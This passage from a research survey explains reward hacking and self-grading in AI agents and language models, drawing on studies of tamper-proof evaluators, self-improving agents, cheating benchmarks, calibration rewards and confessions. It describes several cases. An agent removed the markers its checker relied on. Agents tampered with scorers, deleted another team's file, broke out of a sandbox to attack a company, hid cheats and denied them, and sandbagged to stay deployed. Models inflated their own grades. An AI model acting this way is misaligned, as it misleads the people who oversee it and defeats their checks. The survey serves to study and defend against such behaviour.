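These agents were not trained on the scores they obtained, whereas REALab's standard agents were, and learned to tamper in 78% of episodes. Training a coding agent in an unrestricted folder would likewise reward successful edits to the evaluator. If the evaluator is locked, trying to edit it brings no reward, so training does not directly reinforce the behavior.

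Regimes that locked the evaluator added 25% to 31% to the ordinary agents' median running time, while blocking test files alone added only a few per cent. For the control agent, both restrictions together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' repeated evaluations, each of which can trigger more checks and another computation of the trusted score.

### A system that rewrites its own agent code

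An agent may also be able to edit the program that runs it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to do this. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then tests the result on programming tasks.

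Each agent consists of a language model and a Python program that contains its prompts, its tools and the steps it follows. The system starts with one agent and repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
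4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The language model's weights, the programming tasks, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed. The system could change any part of the agent's own Python code. The score worked as a reward without any gradient, by determining which agents were likely to have descendants.

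After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, while the original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included a tool that replaces specific text instead of overwriting the whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best one.

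Such gains could come from quirks of the benchmark, so Zhang and colleagues tested each winning agent on the other benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent improved the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Much of the first agent's gain was therefore real programming ability, while the second agent's improvements were more specialised.

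### A perfect score without solving the problem

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result. In one case it wrote that software tests had passed, although it had not run any.

The researchers replaced the usual score with one that measured this fault, the model's imitation of tool records in its own text. The agent's program put special markers in its records whenever it used a tool. The model copied these markers when it imitated the records, so a checking function searched its text for them. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding imitations. An agent with no imitations could earn up to 2 if the model used real tools at every step.

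One agent reached the perfect average score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking function could no longer detect invented results. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent had not fixed the underlying problem. They could trace its score to the edit that disabled the check because the archive records every code change. Another agent scored 1.67 without disabling the check, after its lineage had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the output.

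The checking function was hidden from the agents while they modified themselves, and no agent altered it. But the function relied on markers that the agent's own code produced, so this was reward-input tampering, much like the fake diamonds on the gridworld agent's camera. Locking the evaluator, as *RewardHackingAgents* does, would not have prevented it, because the unmodified checking function would have received the same misleading text. A record of tool use kept by a program outside the agent's code would have been harder to falsify.

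Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the function somewhat reduced this kind of cheating. But the instruction to leave the markers alone also revealed to the agents that the markers existed.

The researchers ran all their agents in isolated environments with time limits. They suggest that future versions could include an unmodifiable component that evaluates the rest of the system and can halt it. They also want to let the system change its own rules for choosing parents and, eventually, the training of its language model. An outside evaluator would then be more important, because the system could alter the process that selects its successors.

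*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems that extend the idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole lines of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

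| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

"Cheating" here includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

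The differences between the leading models may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and the worst ones is much too large to be due to chance. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other tests in 2026 found more cheating by models from the same two companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, where cheating meant breaking the rules of the test or going beyond the task, for instance by searching the internet for the answer. The rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 attempts in 475 runs), according to the Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin,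 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to it when asked. The models AISI tested are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's test, so the results are compatible with a real improvement. But newer models don't improve on every measure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, with its safety filters switched off, carried out unauthorised cyber activity in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

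A low rate of cheating can also depend on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams that shared a record of their submissions. When Vaid told them that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejection deterred only some agents, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

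The cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A model that rarely cheats alone may therefore cheat often in a team, and testing agents individually would not reveal this.

Task difficulty also affects how often agents cheat, because an agent that can complete a task honestly has less to gain from a shortcut. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and found reward hacking rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model, but models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks.

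User reports can't show how often this happens in everyday work, because nobody knows how many runs went well without anyone posting about them. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the site Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and labels 45 as test tampering and 87 as falsified metrics.

### What a locked script leaves open

Restricting access is one of the better-supported remedies. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, making the environment harder to exploit reduced cheating by 87.7% without lowering the share of tasks that models completed. Telling a model not to cheat is less reliable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A strict prompt that listed forbidden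 behaviour and threatened automatic failure lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one.

Locking the test files stops a coding agent from editing them, but the agent can still game the reward by writing a program that contains the expected answers to the visible tests. Agents could cheat in either way in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which reports explicit cheating by Codex and Claude Code, two widely used coding agents.

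The usual defence against stored answers is a second set of tests that the agent never sees. Gabor and colleagues compared such tests with a language model that read the agent's work and judged whether the agent had cheated. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Judges do much worse when they have to find a single improper step in a long record. HackBench, a benchmark from Meta, contains 169 records of research agents' work. The records average 264 commands, of which typically only one is a cheat. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cheats and false accusations. Most of the cheats were inserted artificially, so agents that hide their cheating might be even harder to catch.

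Another approach is to plant a loophole on purpose and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with command-line tasks. A program can then detect the cheating without a judge. This method measures an agent's willingness to use a known loophole, but it can't find accidental ones. For those, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of eight recurring flaws from past incidents, so that designers can look for them before an agent does.

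Finally, separate evaluation works only if agents cannot break the separation. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. For agents with these abilities, storing the scoring script in another folder is not enough, and protecting the reward function requires securing the whole surrounding system.

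## Two language models rewarded with the grades they give themselves

A model whose reward is the grade it gives itself only has to write a higher number to inflate its score, while a coding agent has to edit a script, falsify a record or break out of its test environment. In 2025, Africa and Ting trained two small language models this way to find out whether the models would learn to inflate their grades and what would happen to their work.

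The models were Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, and Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion. Each learned to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round, the model produced one response and received one reward. Training used REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, and subtracted a running average of earlier rewards from each reward.

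### Three training conditions

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside score |
| Honest | Yes | The outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

"Honest" describes the reward in that condition. The grades themselves may be far from accurate.

In Selfgrade, unlike Control, the model grades its own answer and that grade is the reward. If grades in Selfgrade were too high, they might just reflect models' bias towards their own work. Honest uses the same prompts as Selfgrade and also has the model answer and then grade itself, so the two differ only in which number the learning algorithm receives as the reward. If grades end up higher in Selfgrade than in Honest by more than chance would explain, the cause is the model's control of its reward.

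The comparison is harder to interpret for accuracy, because making the grade the reward also removes the outside score. The model is then no longer rewarded for answering correctly, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone, even if the grades did not change.

### Why the top grade is the best choice

Africa and Ting prove a lemma about when manipulating a reward beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is again the discount factor. The lemma assumes that the agent can always take some manipulating action with an expected reward of 1, and that every honest action has an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.

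An agent that manipulates at every step collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, the same maximum that the hedonistic agent reached by setting its utility to the constant 1. Now suppose that the agent acts honestly once and then does as well as possible. It gets at most r for the honest step and at most γ/(1 − γ) for everything afterwards. Since 1/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ/(1 − γ), the difference between the two plans is at least

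[1 + γ/(1 − γ)] − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

This is positive, so an optimal agent always manipulates.

If a model's best answer is worth 0.2 and γ = 0.9, always claiming full marks is worth 10, while giving one honest grade first is worth at most 0.2 + 9 = 9.2. The gap is 0.8 for any γ. In the experiment, each round brings a single reward, so the choice is between 1 and 0.2.

The strict preference disappears if the model can do the task perfectly, because then r = 1 and an honest grade earns as much as an inflated one. But the reward still gives the model no reason to do the task, since nonsense graded 1 earns as much as a perfect answer graded 1.

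The lemma describes the best policy for this reward but does not show that training will find it. A model that never gave itself a high grade would never learn that high grades are rewarded.

### What the models did

Llama learned to inflate its own grades when they were its reward for writing summaries. The reward rose close to 1, while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from outside the model, accuracy was about 0.20.

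Africa and Ting measure grade inflation, the average self-assigned grade minus the average true score. On summarisation it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and about 0.55 in Honest, so letting the model control its reward added about 0.37. If accuracy in the Honest run was also about 0.20, the average grade there was about 0.75, compared with 0.95 or a little more in Selfgrade. Somewhat more than half of the added inflation would then have come from higher grades and the rest from weaker summaries.

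Part of the 0.55 gap could come from comparing two different scales. A good summary can use different words from the reference, so a ROUGE score of 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five is right. A model that gives its summary 0.75 may be judging how useful the summary is. The difference between Honest and Selfgrade is more informative, since both conditions use the same measure.

Inflation in Selfgrade was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that an ambiguous task such as summarisation makes the honest payoff look poor, so the certain payoff from a high grade becomes attractive earlier in training. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that grades cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate by at most 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

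Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in Selfgrade while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting read this as a sign that sufficiently capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward that add up, but correct arithmetic added nothing to the reward in this condition. Mistral could probably do much of the arithmetic already, and training did little to discourage it. Once nearly every grade is 1, the running average is also close to 1, and the difference between them is close to 0. The updates then almost cease, so abilities that have survived until that point are likely to last.

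The experiment is small and uses models well below the frontier and about the simplest manipulation one could design. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly.

### Ignoring a grade does not make it accurate

The Honest condition removes the reward for inflation, but it doesn't reward accurate grades either. Write R for the outside score of an answer y, b for the running average of rewards, and g for the grade. The part of the update that concerns the grade is

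(R − b) ∇log π(g | y).

Neither R nor b depends on which grade the model gives this answer, so the update averages to zero over the possible grades, for the same reason that corruption cancels out in decoupled approval. As a result, a model that starts out overconfident can stay that way.

Models are often overconfident graders to begin with. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), a model scored responses against rubrics it had written, and a teacher model scored the same responses with the same rubrics. The first model's scores averaged 1.23, compared with 0.95 for the teacher's. It scored 56% of the responses higher than the teacher did and 23% lower. The teacher may also be wrong, so the gap measures disagreement between the two models and is only an estimate of how much the first model inflated its scores.

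The grades can still change when training pushes them neither up nor down on average, because the same weights produce both the answer and the grade. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with correctness as the only reward. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

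Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades have no effect on its reward. Their experiment does not test this.

### Scoring the grade against an outside check

To make grades accurate, the designer has to reward accuracy. Suppose that an outside check returns z = 1 for a correct answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, and that the model loses (g − z)², the squared error of its grade. If the answer has a 20% chance of being right, the expected losses for two possible grades are

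grade of 1: 0.2 × 0² + 0.8 × 1² = 0.8

grade of 0.2: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16.

For an answer with any probability p of being right, the expected loss is

E[(g − z)²] = p(1 − p) + (g − p)².

The first term does not depend on the grade, and the second is smallest when g = p, so the model does best when its grade equals its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. This one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier described in 1950 for assessing forecasts.

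A reward based only on this loss has a serious flaw, because the model also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a grade of 0 has no error at all, while an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected loss of 0.16. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine the calibration score with a reward for correctness:

reward = z − (g − z)².

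The table gives the expected reward for three kinds of behaviour under three rewards.

| Behaviour | Own grade as reward | Calibration only | Correctness plus calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of being right, grade 1 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 20% chance of being right, grade 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Deliberately wrong, grade 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reward favours a different row, and only the combined reward favours an honest attempt with an accurate grade.

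Damani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Substituting the formula for the expected loss gives an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) − (g − p)² = p² − (g − p)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, the best grade is g = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. But at p = 0.2, an honest attempt earns on average only 0.04 more than giving up.

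The proof does not work for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises a confident mistake without limit, and its calibration term can outweigh the reward for correctness. If an honest answer has probability p = 0.2 of being correct, its expected reward is about −0.30, so a deliberately wrong answer with a grade of 0 gets a higher reward. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer only when its chance of success is above about 65%.

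The researchers confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or give up by answering −1 with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give up almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. But on ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier score, so the flaw in the reward does not always show up in behaviour.

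### Calibrated grades in practice

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed to be sure of the answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1.

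To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every group, its calibration error equals its grade inflation.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
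| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

An accuracy of 0.63 and a calibration error of 0.37 add up to 1, so the model trained on correctness alone gave itself nearly full marks every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, it roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large.

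The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. When the researchers prompted the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on calibration still had an error of only 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

A second network, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were correct, can also provide such estimates. It reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, and on mathematics it was better than the self-grading model at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a developer then has to train and run two large models.

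The team also tested calibration as the only reward, starting from the model already trained on correctness. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration but no correct answers. When the researchers applied the same reward only to the analysis and confidence parts of the output, it could no longer directly reinforce bad answers, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

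### Conflicts with accuracy

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they applied the combined reward to Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% when trained on correctness alone. The set has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the gap was much smaller, at 56.5% against 57.4%.

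They explain this drawback as a conflict between gradients. Suppose a model is overconfident on average but still tends to give higher confidence to its correct answers. Making correct answers more probable then also raises its average confidence, while improving calibration requires lowering it. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Damani and colleagues, because the theorem describes the best possible policy and the conflict arises during training toward that policy.

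Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by rewarding the two parts of the output separately. Only correctness affects the updates to the reasoning and answer. The reward for the confidence depends on how close the confidence is to a target, which blends the correctness of this answer with the share of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were correct. This method reached 41.6% on the AIME problems and had a lower average calibration error than the combined reward, 0.128 against 0.139.

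### Grades that a model never tries

Another difficulty is that a model learns only from the grades it gives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence was mostly high for wrong answers too.

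They show why this slows learning. If a model gives grade i with probability π_i, the gradient that raises or lowers this probability is

π_i × (u_i − J),

where u_i is the expected reward for grade i and J is the average over all grades. Return to the answer with a 20% chance of being right, and suppose that the model gives it a grade of 1 in 99% of cases and 0.2 in the other 1%. Under the squared-error reward, the gradient towards the accurate grade is 0.01 × (−0.16 + 0.7936), or about 0.006. If the model gave each grade half the time, the gradient would be 0.16, about 25 times larger.

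The same formula makes grade inflation easy to learn. If Llama's grades for its summaries averaged around 0.75 without any reward for high grades, it was presumably giving high grades often from the start, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce.

Even after training with the combined reward, Qwen3-8B's confidence responded weakly to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's correctness. They trained on equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model learned to state low and middling confidence. It learned to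 state confidence from both correct and incorrect answers, but learned reasoning only from the correct ones.

This lowered calibration error for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. With the combined reward, the error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other kinds of questions, and accuracy rose slightly.

### Proofs that come with their own marks

A mathematical proof is harder to check than a short answer, because a correct final result can follow from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in ordinary language and grades them. They noticed that when a model wrote and graded a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes.

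The researchers first trained the verifier, a language model that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematical experts had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their scores. But it could still earn a high reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. When they included this model's assessment in the verifier's reward, the average quality score it gave the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before.

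The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. If both are in the required format, its reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |g − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, g is the model's own score, and m is the quality of its written assessment. If the assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
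|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A false claim of success lowers the reward, but a deliberately bad proof with an honest score earns only 0.24, so the model has little incentive to give up either. The prompt also contains the marking rules and states that the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

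This reward uses the absolute difference between the two scores, which, unlike the Brier score, does not encourage the model to state a probability. Suppose a proof has a 20% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. The model then earns more on average by giving itself 0 than by giving itself 0.5 or 1. In such a case, it does best by giving the score it considers most likely. This suits a three-level mark but would be a poor way to teach the model to report how confident it is.

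At test time, the model can use its own marks to decide whether to keep working. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Shao and colleagues let it revise each proof until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts, and they ran this process 32 times per problem. The proofs the model marked highest scored well above average with the verifier, so its marks were informative about quality.

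In a larger search, the final model generated many proofs and checked each one 64 times. Human experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. These results from the whole system were excellent for late 2025, but they don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues do not compare the model with one trained without it.

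The outside check is also less separate than in Africa and Ting's experiment. In each round, the team trained the verifier first and then started the proof-writing model from its weights. From the second round on, the new verifier started from a model that combined both abilities. In the last two rounds, repeated automatic checks replaced human labels. The team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, and this comparison is the main evidence that the standard did not drift.

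### A separate reward for admitting mistakes

DeepSeek's reward adds the marks for the proof and the self-assessment into one number. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards the answer and the self-assessment separately. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, then writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

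In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as not noticing a mistake.

The judge of a confession usually has no access to the truth, so the model might learn to deceive this judge too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is often the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But in the confession, the model can show how it tricked the tests. If the judge accepts this admission more than half the time and a denial only half the time, admitting the trick earns more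 reward than denying it.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge also scored the confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Such a judge can check a sentence the model has pointed out much more easily than it can find a miscounted one itself.

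The argument is weaker when a failure is hard to demonstrate or the model hasn't noticed it. Barak and colleagues also found one test on which confessions seemed to get worse with training. The test covered models that deliberately do badly because a rule bars high scorers from being deployed. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say why.

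## Self-rewarding language models, which write and judge with one network

A language model can also judge its work in a separate step after writing it. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop built on this idea. One network writes several answers to a request and then scores them. Training makes the best answer more probable, and the updated network writes and judges the next batch. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve along with the policy instead of staying frozen.

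### How the loop works

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on two small sets of examples. One set contained 3,200 requests with answers written by people. The other contained 1,630 examples of judging, each with a justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote these judgements, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as people had, so the judge started with some human guidance.

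Each round of self-rewarding then went as follows:

1. A fixed model wrote new requests.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each request.
3. The same model scored each answer three times under a written rubric, and the program averaged the scores.
4. The program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, skipped the request if they tied, and trained the model on the pairs.

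The rubric adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Its wording strongly affects how well the model judges. Before any training on judging examples, the model ranked 65.1% of answer pairs the same way people did with this rubric, but only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality instead of adding up points.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it minimises

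−log σ(β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)]),

where π₀ is the model at the start of the round, β sets how strongly training holds the model to π₀, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

### Why leniency earns nothing

In Africa and Ting's experiment, training rewarded high grades directly. In the self-rewarding loop, the scores only determine which answers go into a pair, and the new training data doesn't include the text of the judgement. Suppose four answers score 4.2, 3.9, 3.5 and 3.0. A judge that adds half a point to each still ranks the same answers first and last, so training is unchanged. Leniency matters only near the top of the scale, where answers start to tie at 5, leaving no pair to train on.

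Training can still change the judge. The updated network judges the next round, and nothing in the loop checks whether its grading standards have improved.

### Gains over two rounds

Yuan and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, using GPT-4 to pick the winner. They also measured how often the model, when judging, ranked two answers in the same order as people had.

| Stage | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge agrees with people | Average answer length (characters) |
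|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One round of self-rewarding | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model's judging improved although its training added no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a kind of instruction-following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging.

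The win rates are harder to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models again beat a baseline by wider margins. The loop did little to improve mathematics and logical reasoning, and scores on some standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly. The researchers concluded that it mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew. They expected the gains to level off eventually, but ran too few rounds to see this.

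### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended the method, using a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers suspected that self-rewarding levels off because it trains the model to write but not to judge, so they gave the model a third role as a "meta-judge". The model judges each answer 11 times, and the program selects the answers whose scores vary most. The meta-judge then compares pairs of these judgements and decides which applies the rubric more accurately. DPO trains the model on the preferred judgements as well as the preferred answers.

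To counter the growth in length, the researchers also had the program prefer the shortest of the answers scoring at or near the top. They applied the same rule to an ordinary self-rewarding model for comparison. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
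| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at around 2,000 characters in both columns, so length does not explain the gain from self-rewarding. Self-rewarding nearly stopped improving in the fourth round, while meta-rewarding continued to improve. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult requests, self-rewarding finished at 27.3% and meta-rewarding at 29.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be due to chance.

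Training the judge brought back a problem that the original loop had avoided, because the judge's scores were now part of the text that training rewarded. The meta-judge favored high scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The judge's scores became inflated, with the average for a fixed set of answers rising from 4.1 to above 4.7. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allowed only whole numbers. These fractions helped a little, because they separated good answers that would otherwise have been crowded together at the top of the scale.

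The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgement came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and report that this bias hindered further improvement in the third.

Whether the judge became more accurate depends on the test. When each model picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with the final meta-rewarding model on 79.3% of the pairs and with the final self-rewarding model on 78.4%. On pairs that GPT-4 had ranked beforehand, the two models agreed with it 59.5% and 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last. The researchers think this is because the model's answers had become less like the human ones in the test.

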